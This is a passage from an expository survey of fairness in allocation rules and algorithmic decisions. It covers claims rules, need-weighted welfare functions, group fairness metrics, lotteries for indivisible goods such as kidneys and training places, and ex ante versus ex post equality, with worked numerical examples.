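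Economists also study these rules as ways to divide a bankrupt's estate among creditors. Thomson, in *Lorenz Rankings of Rules for the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, traces both equal awards (the second row) and equal losses (the fourth) to the twelfth-century scholar Maimonides. Bosmans and Lauwers (2007), in *Lorenz comparisons of nine rules for the adjudication of conflicting claims*, place equal awards at the top of the Lorenz ranking and equal losses at the bottom. But Izquierdo and Rafels, in *An egalitarian approach for the adjudication of conflicting claims*, show that several rival rules are egalitarian relative to a suitable reference point, so a preference for equality does little to narrow the choice.

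A welfare function based on the share of need met can also favor the patient who needs less. Moving an hour from the sicker patient to the healthier one lowers the first patient's share by 10 percentage points and raises the second's by 50, so the sum of the shares goes up. Maximizing the sum of their square roots would give the sicker patient 1.5 hours and the healthier one 7.5, the reverse of the division that equalizes the shares. Using logarithms instead would give each patient 4.5 hours, regardless of need. Capping each share at 100% reduces the problem, but both functions then give the sicker patient 7 hours and the healthier one 2, which still meets the healthier patient's need in full.

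A designer can restore equal shares by weighting each patient's share by their need. The sicker patient then counts five times as much as the healthier one, and someone has to justify that weight. Shortfalls need no weighting, because moving an hour from one patient to the other always changes each shortfall by exactly one hour. But equalizing shortfalls can disadvantage people with small needs. If the patients needed 10 hours and 1 hour, the second would get nothing.

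Equalising amounts, shares or shortfalls can fail if treatment is useless below some threshold. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. Giving everyone four units equalises all three, but everyone dies. Giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. With a threshold like this, the clinic can cure only the healthier patient.

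### Can axioms settle the choice?

Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2025), in *Proportional redistribution*, try to select a rule by axioms. In their model each person has an income and a need, and a rule divides the total income afresh. They assume that the rule gives the same amount to people with the same income and need, that small changes in the data have small effects, and that multiplying all incomes and needs by the same number multiplies everyone's amount by it too. They then add three conditions:

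- No group can change its total by shifting incomes and needs among its own members.
- Applying the rule a second time changes nothing.
- A person with no income and no needs gets nothing.

Only two rules meet all of these conditions. One leaves everyone's income as it is, and the other divides the total in proportion to need. Anyone who thinks need should matter must therefore choose the proportional rule, which gives the two patients 7.5 and 1.5 hours.

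The last condition excludes equal shortfalls. Suppose the two patients are joined by a third person who has no hours and needs none. The total shortfall is still 3, so equal shortfalls of 1 each would give the three people 9, 1 and −1 hours, and the newcomer would owe the clinic an hour. Without this condition, many more rules qualify. They give the sicker of the original two patients 4.5 + 4b hours and the healthier one 4.5 − 4b, where b may depend on how much of the total need the clinic can meet. Setting b to 0 gives equal hours, 0.75 gives equal shares and 1 gives equal shortfalls.

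One could keep equal shortfalls but let no one go below zero, which would give the three people 8.5, 0.5 and 0. This breaks the condition about groups. If the second and third people had needs of 1 each instead of 2 and 0, they would get nothing, so they could gain half an hour by combining their needs under one name. Creditors can do this by selling debts to each other, but the condition has much less force for treatment because patients cannot transfer an illness, which also weakens the argument for proportionality there.

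People favour proportionality when the claims are debts. *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (2015) estimates that about 85% of participants in a bankruptcy experiment endorsed it. Some chose equal losses, and almost nobody chose equal awards. Unlike a debt, however, a need for care usually has no agreed amount.

### Large claims and strong claims

The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024) point out in *How to be absolutely fair Part I* that a claim has an amount as well as a strength. Suppose a man owes 20 to one friend and 60 to another but has only 40. The claims are equally strong but differ in amount, so he should pay 10 and 30. Now suppose two partners worked one day and three days a week on a project worth 20. Each has a claim to the same 20,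 but the second partner's claim is three times as strong, so they should get 5 and 15.

Need can affect either the size or the strength of a claim. A patient who needs 10 hours of treatment has a larger claim than one who needs 2, but not necessarily a stronger one. Two other patients might both need 5 hours, with the first patient's treatment twice as urgent. If the clinic has 6 hours, it should give the first patient 4 and the second 2. If it has 9, the same ratio would give them 6 and 3, but the first can use only 5. Capping the first patient at 5 hours and keeping the ratio would give the second 2.5 and waste the remaining 1.5.

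Wintein and Heilmann would give them 5 and 4, because they hold that satisfying claims as far as possible takes priority over satisfying them in proportion. Without that priority, Broome's formula has its own levelling-down problem. The man with 40 could pay his friends 5 and 15, keep the other 20, and be just as fair by that formula.

Heilmann and Wintein (2017), in *How to be fairer*, argue that the proportional rule doesn't follow from a general principle of fairness. Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, argues that if fairness is only the proportionate satisfaction of claims, it cannot help determine, before anything is divided, what claims people should have. This is a practical problem for algorithms because the needs usually come from an assessment. If the assessment records the sicker patient's need as 7 hours instead of 10, the clinic gives that patient 7 hours and the other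 patient 2, and every need-adjusted index is zero.

### How much do fairness metrics have to do with justice?

Need is only one possible reason to give people different amounts. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) consider an employment agency that predicts who will still be unemployed in six months and has a limited number of training places. A strict egalitarian would serve all jobseekers equally. Someone who thinks people should get what they deserve might favour those who had contributed most to public welfare. A sufficientarian, who thinks everyone should have enough, would choose people below some threshold of resources, and a prioritarian would start with those in the greatest hardship.

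Kuppler and colleagues compared these theories with the usual group fairness metrics and found a matching metric for only two. They consider both matches flawed. Equal error rates apply the idea of equal opportunity to the algorithm's mistakes. Demographic parity reflects luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should lose out through bad luck they are not responsible for.

Kuppler and colleagues object to equal error rates because the rates can match between men and women while the program still makes more mistakes about people who will stay unemployed than about people who will find work. They see no reason why anyone should face a higher risk of a wrong prediction. Demographic parity ignores real differences in need. Suppose that, because of discrimination by employers, 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men will still be out of work in six months, and the agency has 100 places. Parity gives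 50 places to each group, so ten women who need training miss out, while ten places go to men who would have found work anyway.

Kuppler and colleagues would therefore separate the prediction from the decision. The prediction should describe the world accurately, including the effects of discrimination, and the agency should then choose a rule that corrects for those effects. The transfer principle, applied to need-adjusted benefits, could be part of such a rule. But this approach relies on the decision-maker's good intentions. If an agency accurately predicts that women will struggle to find work, it can give them more help or decide that they are not worth helping.

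In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) uses Rawls's theory of justice to choose between fairness metrics. He proposes identifying the most vulnerable group and choosing the metric that has the greatest effect on it. He notes that demographic parity in lending can leave a disadvantaged group with more loans it cannot afford, so a metric based on wrongful approvals may protect the group better. This approach gives designers a way to choose a metric only if they already accept Rawls's theory.

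### Judging the deviations from a just allocation

A theory of justice describes what each person should get, and no real system achieves that exactly. Hertweck and colleagues, who call their view approximate justice, think a designer should measure how far people are from what they should get, and then separately use group metrics to check whether some groups bear more of these deviations than others. They think it was a mistake to expect group metrics to implement a theory of justice.

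They illustrate the difference with six people who are about equally talented and motivated. Three belong to group A and three to a marginalized group, B.

| Hourly wage | €10 | €20 | €30 | €40 | €50 | €60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Second distribution | B | B | B | A | A | A |

Every anonymous index and welfare function gives both distributions the same value, and leximin ranks them equally. Yet in the second, everyone in the marginalized group earns less than anyone in group A. Hertweck and colleagues argue that someone who cares about the worst-off has reason to prefer the first distribution if they also care about unequal opportunities.

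Neither check can replace the other, because the opposite failure is also possible. A bank clerk who decides loans by tossing a coin favours no group, but refuses about half of the applicants who would repay.

The right way to compare groups depends on the theory of justice. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and everyone needs 5 units of something. In the first group, 95 people have 5.1 units and 5 have none, so the average is about 4.8. In the second, 95 people have 4.9 units and 5 have 10, so the average is about 5.2. A sufficientarian who compared averages would think the second group was doing better, although 95% of its members don't have enough. Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of each group above the threshold.

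Their approach does not determine how much individual injustice to accept for a more even spread across groups, which they regard as a moral question. It also needs an agreed ideal to measure from. If the clinic gives 7.5 and 1.5 hours to patients who need 10 and 2, both receive the same share of their need, so neither deviates from that ideal. If the ideal is equal shortfalls, each patient is an hour away from it.

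### Which groups count?

A designer needs a list of groups to check how deviations are spread. Deriving that list from the theory of justice sets a standard that almost no procedure can meet, as Cangiotti and Loi (2022) prove in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*. On this approach, whatever justifies unequal treatment counts as desert, every other trait is morally arbitrary, and equally deserving people should have the same chances whatever their arbitrary traits.

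In a criminal trial, for example, innocence is what makes a person deserve acquittal. A court can give equally deserving people the same chance of acquittal across a single trait such as sex. Suppose it convicts three quarters of guilty defendants and a tenth of innocent ones, among both men and women. The court then meets the standard for sex, but the share of convictions that are wrong can still differ between men and women. With 2,000 guilty and 4,000 innocent men, 400 of the 1,900 men it convicts are innocent, or 21%. With 500 guilty and 3,500 innocent women, 350 of the 725 women it convicts are innocent, or 48%.

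The proof concerns all arbitrary traits at once. It applies to any procedure that sometimes makes mistakes and is deterministic, meaning that the same facts always lead to the same verdict. The facts that lead to a conviction, which might include the evidence, a witness's manner and the judge's mood, together define a trait that a defendant either has or lacks. This trait differs from guilt because the procedure makes mistakes, so it counts as morally arbitrary. If the court convicts some innocent people and acquits others, an innocent defendant with the trait is certain to be convicted and one without it is certain to go free. If the court's only mistakes are wrongful acquittals, the same argument applies to guilty defendants.

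Only three kinds of procedure give people with the same claim the same prospects: one that makes no errors, one that treats everyone the same, and one that decides by chance. A coin toss, for example, gives every innocent defendant the same chance of acquittal, but it gives guilty defendants that chance too.

One could object that evidence is not arbitrary, since people with strong evidence against them are more likely to be guilty. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex may also be correlated with guilt, and convicting people because of their sex would still be unfair. That is a fair challenge to any simple definition of "arbitrary", but the group in the proof is still odd, because its members have nothing in common except the facts that decided their cases. The proof therefore shows that "anything other than desert" is too broad a definition of an arbitrary trait, but it does little to discredit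 equal error rates for men and women. Cangiotti and Loi favour looking for a narrower definition, though they acknowledge that one could instead give up group fairness and minimize injustice overall.

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) offers a narrower definition that counts only socially salient groups, such as religious or ethnic groups. It requires that people who are equal in whatever justifies inequality, whether need, responsibility or merit, have the same prospects regardless of which of these groups they belong to. In one example, a program grades the papers of 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. Whichever grade it gives, it is right two thirds of the time in both groups. But a Muslim student whose paper deserves an A has a 99.5% chance of getting one, while a Buddhist student whose paper is just as good has a 2% chance. If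 the quality of a paper is what justifies its grade, the program is unfair even though its grades are equally reliable for both groups.

Loi and colleagues also use the restriction to answer philosophers who reject equal error rates. Brian Hedden and Robert Long describe algorithms that seem fair although their error rates differ between groups. Loi and colleagues reply that the groups in those examples have no social significance. Another critic, Beigang, describes an algorithm that makes more wrongful predictions about one ethnic group only because it is biased against young people, and the group has more of them. Loi and colleagues still consider it unfair to the ethnic group. The disagreement is about whether a group can have a complaint when its ethnicity is not part of the cause. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann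 and colleagues, 2023) counts only groups whose defining trait is a plausible direct or indirect cause of the inequality.

Even when the right groups are compared, their rates are averages. For this reason, Castro and Loi argue in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that equal error rates are not an application of Broome's principle, which concerns the chances of actual individuals.

### A welfare function that gives priority to groups

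Instead of running two separate checks, a designer can build group disadvantage into the welfare function. Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, do this by applying Kolm's construction twice. They first replace each group's benefits with the equal amount per person that would be just as good, using an aversion to inequality ω. They then combine these amounts across n groups of the same size, using an aversion β that is at least as large:

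W = [(g₁^(1−β) + … + gₙ^(1−β)) / n]^(1/(1−β))

where g₁ to gₙ are the groups' equal amounts. If β and ω are the same, groups make no difference and W is an ordinary anonymous welfare function. If ω is zero, only group averages matter. Fleurbaey and colleagues want to avoid that extreme, partly because inequality within a group may come from circumstances that nobody has recorded, such as genetic differences.

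Their main axiom compares two regressive transfers to the same well-off person in an advantaged group. One takes from a poorer member of that group, and the other takes from someone in a disadvantaged group. The axiom requires the second transfer to reduce welfare more. In their version, the person who loses in the disadvantaged group is also poorer than the one who loses in the advantaged group, so any anonymous function that is strictly averse to inequality also satisfies the axiom. They depart from anonymity by setting β above ω.

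Suppose a care agency serves four clients with similar needs, two in each of two districts. With ω = 1 and β = 2, welfare is as follows.

| Transfer | Better-served district | Worse-served district | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 80 | 20, 25 | 28.7 |
| 5 hours to the client with 80 from the client with 20 in the same district | 15, 85 | 20, 25 | 27.5 |
| 5 hours to the client with 80 from the client with 20 in the other district | 20, 85 | 15, 25 | 26.4 |
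| 2 hours from the client with 25 to the client with 20 in the better-served district | 22, 80 | 20, 23 | 28.4 |

The two 5-hour transfers produce the same four amounts, so an anonymous function assigns them the same value. Here the transfer between districts reduces welfare about twice as much as the other.

The transfer in the last row moves 2 hours from a client with 25 to a client with 20. Pigou and Dalton recommended this kind of transfer, yet here it reduces welfare because the recipient lives in the better-served district. A function that gives priority to groups can therefore violate the transfer principle as well as anonymity. Anyone defending such a function has to tell the client with 20 hours that their neighbour's 80 hours weaken their own claim. This is easier if the districts stand for groups that have suffered discrimination than if they are only administrative areas.

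For the wage distributions above, the same values of ω and β give inequality of 0.16 when the groups alternate and 0.24 when one group has the three lowest wages, whether that group is A or B. The function treats the groups symmetrically and gives priority to whichever is worse off now, so it does not account for a group's history of mistreatment. A designer who wants to include that history must add weights for particular groups.

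Priority between groups also requires the adjustment for need. If the two clients in the worse-served district need only 20 and 25 hours, they already have all the care they can use. A function computed from raw hours would still favour moving hours to them from the client with 80 hours, even if that client needs 100.

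## Yes-or-no decisions, lotteries and scores

An agency can move hours of care between clients a few at a time. A kidney, a job interview or a place on a training course is different, because each person either gets one or does not.

Suppose an agency has 20 training places for 100 jobseekers, and a place counts as a benefit of 1. Whichever 20 people it picks, the sorted benefit vector is 80 zeros followed by 20 ones. Each anonymous index therefore has the same value whether the agency chooses the people with most to gain, the first 20 in the alphabet or the director's friends. The transfer principle cannot rank these choices either, because the agency can only move a whole place, which makes two people swap positions.

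The value of the Gini index follows from its formula. With k places for n people, each of the k people with a place differs by 1 from each of the n − k people without one. Counting every pair in both directions, the gaps add up to 2k(n − k). The formula divides this by 2n² times the average benefit, k/n, which leaves

G = 1 − k/n

For the agency this is 0.8, whoever gets the places. Five more places would lower it to 0.75, but changing how the agency selects people would not lower it. GE(2) also depends only on k/n. A benefit measure that compares each decision with the one the person deserved can distinguish between selections, but with a fixed number of places it ranks them by accuracy alone.

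### Making chances the benefit

A designer can get around this by treating each person's chance of being selected as the benefit. If a hospital has one kidney and two equally suitable patients, Ana and Ben, giving it to Ana produces the vector (1, 0). Tossing a fair coin gives chances of (½, ½), which Lorenz-dominates (1, 0). But after the toss, one patient has a kidney and the other has nothing, so the Gini index of the outcomes is 0.5, the same as without the toss.

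Lotteries make places divisible, because applicants can be given any chances between 0 and 1 that add up to the number of places. Suppose four applicants for two places should have chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The organiser lays these chances end to end along a line of length 2 and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The places go to the applicants whose stretches contain that number and that number plus one. The fourth applicant always gets a place, and the other goes to the second applicant if the number is below 0.2 and to the third otherwise.

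Kidney exchange programmes often have several plans that match the largest possible number of patients. An index computed from outcomes gives these plans the same score, and standard software returns whichever one it happens to find. Chang and colleagues compared this practice with a leximin lottery over the largest plans, using 25 pools of 200 patient-donor pairs built from real data. The lottery matched as many patients as the standard software, and gave pairs that the software almost never matched about a one-in-five chance of a match. Randomly reordering the software's input worked about as well. If a programme allows only swaps between two pairs, there is a lottery over the largest plans whose match probabilities Lorenz-dominate those of any other lottery.

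In kidney exchange, medical compatibility limits the chances each patient can have. The training agency has no such limits, so the Lorenz-dominant lottery gives all 100 jobseekers a 20% chance, regardless of how much each would gain. The transfer principle therefore requires the agency to disregard everything it knows about the jobseekers when applied to their chances, and gives it no basis for choosing among them when applied to outcomes.

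### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Harsanyi held that a society facing risk should maximize the expected sum of people's utilities. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that this leaves no reason to toss a coin for the kidney. The sum is 1 whether Ana or Ben receives it, so under Harsanyi's rule, tossing a coin and giving the kidney to Ana are equally good. Diamond thought tossing the coin was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

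Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the problem extends well beyond Harsanyi's sum. Suppose we accept anonymity, so that a kidney for Ana is exactly as good as a kidney for Ben, and also accept that two policies are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands. On heads, flipping the coin and always choosing Ana both give her the kidney. On tails, the coin gives it to Ben, which is equally good by anonymity. The two policies must therefore be equally good. The argument covers every anonymous welfare function that a designer applies to outcomes, however averse to inequality it is.

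Harsanyi replied that a social planner should follow the same rules of rational choice as anyone else. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, since the dispute is about what those rules are. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who can give a present to only one of her two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather draw lots than choose, and Machina considered her preference rational.

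Harsanyi also argued that Ana and Ben had already had equal chances in the "great lottery of life", since either might have been born in the other's position. But a hospital that always favoured men could use the same argument, because nobody chooses their sex. Mongin and Pivato cite a more formal answer by Simon Grant and colleagues, who argue that lotteries over who a person is need not obey the same axioms as lotteries over what that person gets.

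### Equal chances or equal outcomes

An ex ante egalitarian compares people's expected benefits, while an ex post egalitarian judges how equal each possible outcome is and then averages those judgements. With the kidney, an ex post egalitarian is indifferent and an ex ante egalitarian favours the coin, so someone who holds both views can toss it. In other cases the two views conflict.

Mongin and Pivato take one such case from Adler and his fellow legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. In a version about care, an agency can either give Ana 3 hours a day and Ben 1, or toss a coin to decide who gets 4 hours and who gets none. Under the transfer principle, the coin toss is better ex ante, because each person's expected amount is 2 hours, but the fixed split is better ex post, because (3, 1) Lorenz-dominates (4, 0). Adler and Sanchirico take the ex post view and recommend pursuing "the prospects for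 equity, not the equity of prospects".

Judging lotteries ex post can also mean rejecting the one everyone prefers. Suppose one coin toss decides which of two people gets 81 units and which gets 9, while another decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person expects 45 units from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But if welfare is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, the second toss is better ex post, because welfare is certain to be 13 rather than 12.

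Judging an allocation before the draw (ex ante) and after it can give nearly opposite results. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) describes one allocation that is envy-free ex ante but has less than a 1% chance of being envy-free afterwards, and another that is not envy-free ex ante but has a 99% chance of being envy-free afterwards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third option that Broome adds to Diamond's example, a coin toss that gives Ana and Ben either a benefit of 1 each or nothing each. Each has the same chance of benefiting as under Diamond's coin, but they always end up equal. Broome's coin therefore seems best, then Diamond's, then giving the benefit to Ana outright. However, the first two are equally good on the ex ante view, as are the last two on the ex post view.

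A weighted average of the two views can produce this ranking. Let welfare be three quarters of the worse-off person's benefit plus one quarter of the better-off person's, and let λ be the weight on the ex ante view.

| Policy | Ex ante welfare | Average ex post welfare | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One kidney, fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.25λ |
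| One kidney, to Ana | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Any λ between 0 and 1 gives the ranking above. In the care example, though, the coin beats the fixed hours only if λ is more than one half. The economist Marc Fleurbaey warns that such averages can have the faults of both views. Using one may mean rejecting a policy that everyone prefers, or one whose result is better however the coin lands.

### Should algorithms draw lots?

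Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from Broome's theory of claims. When a good cannot be divided, a chance of getting it is the next best way to respect a claim. Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a transplant and another has 49%. An algorithm that always picks the patient with the higher survival chance gives the second patient no chance of a transplant, although the two claims are almost equally strong.

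This argument supports giving people chances in proportion to their claims, while the transfer principle favours equal chances. The difference matters when claims differ greatly in strength. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that even a weighted lottery can be very unfair, because a patient with a 1% chance of survival might win against one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore allow partial lotteries, which accept the strongest candidates outright, reject the weakest and draw lots among those near the cutoff.

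One test of partial lotteries used Swiss unemployment records from 2003, for a programme with room for a quarter of jobseekers. When models picked the quarter with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, 63.3% of those chosen stayed unemployed for at least a year. The figure for everyone in the data was 44%, which is also what a lottery with equal chances would average. Using a partial lottery for half of the places reduced the 63.3% figure by only 0.8%.

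Another method trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People selected by all 11 versions got a place, and everyone else entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had selected them. For one type of model, this randomized about a third of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. The small loss suggests that the models' rankings near the cutoff contained little information.

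Lotteries can also keep the same people from being rejected by every decision-maker. Suppose four employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants. If all four use the same ranking, 25 people get four interviews each and 75 get none, and the Gini index of interviews is 0.75. If each employer draws lots separately, only about 32 people get none, and the index is about 0.46. Here the lotteries make outcomes as well as chances more equal, so they are also fairer on the ex post view. When Jain and colleagues simulated more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected utility by 2% reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%.

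The main argument against lotteries is that they cannot improve the expected result. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove this for a research funder that knows how review scores relate to quality. A lottery's expected utility is an average over the selections it might make, and the best of those selections is at least as good as the average. The proof assumes that utility depends only on the final selection and the proposals' true quality, so it does not address Diamond's reason for tossing the coin, which was that people's chances matter too.

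A funder that does not trust its probability estimates may want a lottery even if it is not concerned with fairness. If it has one grant and cannot tell which of two proposals is better, choosing one itself may leave the better proposal with no chance of funding. A coin flip gives the better proposal at least an even chance. But a lottery does not help if a standard has to be met in every possible outcome. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves that, when goods arrive one at a time, some rule without randomness can meet any standard that a randomized rule meets in every possible outcome.

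Lotteries can also bring back the arbitrariness they are meant to remove. Research funders in New Zealand and Switzerland, among others, draw lots among middle-ranked proposals. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) describes a funder with two grants that accepts one proposal outright and tosses a coin between two others. One extra point in one review can bring a fourth proposal into the draw, raising its chance of funding from zero to a third. In real review data, a single point could change a proposal's chance by more than 0.3.

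Goldberg and colleagues suggest letting chances rise steadily with scores. Suppose four applicants for two places score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Doubling each score, subtracting 0.6, and setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1 gives the chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 used earlier. The organiser adjusts the amount subtracted so that the chances always add up to 2. If the second applicant's score rises to 0.45, their chance rises only to 0.25.

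Applicants also need a way to check that a draw was honest. New York City uses random numbers to assign school places, but *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) reports that the city does not tell parents or students how it produces the numbers.

Lotteries do not suit every yes-or-no decision. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts and not against other defendants. Lending is a mixed case, because a bank with limited funds has to choose between applicants, but one with plenty can approve everyone it expects to repay.

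### Why a score cannot be transferred

A predicted probability cannot be transferred from one person to another as money can. Suppose a model correctly gives a safer applicant a default risk of 0.1 and a riskier one a risk of 0.3. Changing both scores to 0.2 keeps the total at 0.4 and closes the gap, so it is an improvement under the transfer principle. But the applicants' actual risks have not changed, so the riskier one is still three times as likely to default, and that difference can no longer be seen in the scores.

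The loss of accuracy is easy to calculate. Count a default as 1 and repayment as 0, and measure error by the squared difference between the score and what happens. For a true risk p and a score s, the expected error is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

No score can remove the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when the score equals the true risk.

| Applicant | True risk | Expected error with the true score | Expected error with a score of 0.2 |
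|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Riskier | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Equalizing the scores therefore adds 0.01 to each person's expected error. Comparing scores with default rates, a common check, would not reveal this increase. If the two types of applicant are equally common, 20% of the people with a score of 0.2 will default, which matches their score.

An inequality index of scores also depends on whether the scores predict an outcome or its opposite. The Gini index is 0.25 for default risks of 0.1 and 0.3, but 0.0625 for the matching chances of repayment, 0.9 and 0.7.

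A bank that wants to treat the two applicants alike can change its decision without changing their scores. Suppose it lends each of them 100 for a year, recovers nothing after a default and aims only to break even. Separate interest rates would be about 11% for the safer borrower and 43% for the riskier one. A single rate of 25% also breaks even, but it raises the safer borrower's expected payment by 12.50 and lowers the riskier borrower's by the same amount. This is a real transfer, so the transfer principle can apply to it. The principle supports the single rate only if the riskier borrower is worse off, which the default scores do not measure. The safer borrower may also find a cheaper loan elsewhere, and the bank would then lose money lending only to the riskier one at 25%.

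The same scores can support very different decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calculates the best rules for detaining defendants based on their COMPAS risk scores. With one set of values for correct and mistaken decisions, the best rule is to detain anyone with a score above 0.5. In another case, which requires the same share of detentions to be justified in both groups, the thresholds are 0.05 for non-white defendants and 0.27 for white defendants. The thresholds depend on how bad each mistake is considered to be and what the groups are owed, and changing the risk scores would not settle disagreements about either.

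*Decision-centric fairness* (2025) proposes a method for uses such as choosing which customers get a special offer. It constrains scores only in the range where they can affect a decision, because constraints elsewhere make predictions worse without changing how anyone is treated. Scores within that range may still become less accurate.

### Judging people's welfare after the decision

Defenders of the axioms can accept all of this and reply that the axioms should apply to how well off each person can expect to be once the decision has taken effect, not to a score or a yes-or-no label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise favors measuring inequality in well-being rather than income when people's needs differ.

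When outcomes are measured in welfare, selections of the same size can produce different levels of inequality. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for one training place that would add 10 to either person's welfare. Without it, Ana's welfare would be 10 and Ben's would be 40.

| Decision | Expected welfare of Ana, Ben | Total of the worst-off | Total of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place to Ana | 20, 40 | 20 | 60 |
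| Fair coin | 15, 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Place to Ben | 10, 50 | 10 | 60 |

Giving the place to Ana Lorenz-dominates both alternatives, including the coin. When both would gain equally, a fair coin does better than choosing either person only if the gap between them without the place is less than half of that gain. If Ben's welfare without the place were 12, the coin would give expected levels of (15, 17), which Lorenz-dominates both (20, 12) and (10, 22). With the original levels of 10 and 40, but a gain of 5 for Ana and 20 for Ben, choosing Ana would give (15, 40) and choosing Ben would give (10, 60). The generalized Lorenz curves of these two outcomes cross. The sum of logarithms rates them as equal, because 15 × 40 = 10 × 60, so an agency more averse to inequality than the sum of logarithms implies would choose Ana, and a less averse agency would choose Ben.

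This approach also gives the designer a reason to keep scores accurate. Suppose a loan raises a borrower's welfare by 4 if they repay and lowers it by 10 if they default. The safer applicant, with a default risk of 0.1, can expect to gain 2.6, while the riskier one, with a risk of 0.3, can expect to lose 0.2. If the bank scored both applicants at 0.2, it would calculate a gain of 1.2 for each and lend to both, even though the riskier applicant can expect to be harmed by the loan.

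Comparing people's expected welfare is the ex ante approach, so it does not settle the dispute with the ex post view. A designer who cares more about how people end up would have to calculate overall welfare for each possible outcome and then take the average. Either approach needs an estimate of how much the decision changes each person's welfare, which is hard to obtain. An agency can follow up the people it trained and the people it turned away, but it never observes how the same person fares both with and without a training place.

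## What people already have, and who is counted

Most proposals for algorithms apply the axioms only to what the algorithm hands out, not to what people already have. Suppose a programme divides 10 units between two people with incomes of 10 and 50, and each unit is worth one unit of income.

| Benefits (poorer, richer) | Totals | Gini of benefits | Gini of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 18, 52 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
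| 5, 5 | 15, 55 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2, 8 | 12, 58 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The equal split Lorenz-dominates the other two when only benefits are compared, but giving 8 to the poorer person dominates when benefits are added to what each person already has. A designer who switched from that split to equal benefits would widen the gap in totals from 34 to 40. An anonymous index of benefits can't detect this because it ignores who receives each benefit.

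If nobody with a higher income gets a smaller benefit, the people with the lowest incomes also have the lowest benefits, so any Lorenz improvement in benefits also improves the distribution of income plus benefits. This guarantee doesn't cover programmes meant to help the poor, because they deliberately give larger benefits to people with lower incomes.

One set of allocations can dominate another within every programme but not in total, even when people start out equal. Suppose two programmes each divide 10 units between the same two people. A split of 6 and 4 dominates one of 8 and 2. If both programmes choose 6 and 4 and favour the same person, the totals are 12 and 8. If both choose 8 and 2 but favour different people, the totals are 10 and 10, which dominates 12 and 8.

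### Effects on the whole population

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) propose judging an algorithm by how it changes inequality in the full population, including people it never scores. They separate merit, which is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, from the outcome that matters to the person. In hiring, merit is the applicant's productivity, and the outcome might be the applicant's income.

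They compare this approach with predictive parity, a group fairness metric that is satisfied when the people an algorithm approves have the same average merit in every group. In one of their examples, four kinds of people are equally common, and a job adds 1 to a person's outcome. The employer receives a subsidy for hiring members of the disadvantaged group until the government ends it.

| Group and merit | Outcome without a job | With the subsidy | After it ends |
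|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the subsidy, only half of the disadvantaged people hired are productive, compared with all of the advantaged ones, so the employer violates predictive parity. Ending the subsidy restores parity but raises the variance of outcomes from 3/16 to 1/2.

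Ending the subsidy also removes a job, so the total shrinks as the spread widens. But the conflict remains when the number of jobs is fixed at one for every two people. If the disadvantaged group gets all the jobs, everyone ends up with 1. If the productive people get them, the outcomes are 2, 1, 1 and 0.

Better prediction can have the same effect. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 60% of the other would be productive. Suppose also that an employer who cannot tell people apart within a group finds it profitable to hire everyone, so average merit differs between the groups hired. If the employer then learns exactly who is productive and hires only them, predictive parity holds, but 30% of people lose their jobs.

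Kasy and Abebe locate such conflicts by calculating three numbers for each kind of applicant: the effects of approving slightly more of them on the decision-maker's objective, on the gap in merit between groups, and on a chosen measure of inequality or welfare. The effect of any small policy change on each goal is the average, across applicants, of the change in approval rate multiplied by the matching number. The goals conflict wherever approving more of some kind of applicant advances one goal and sets back another.

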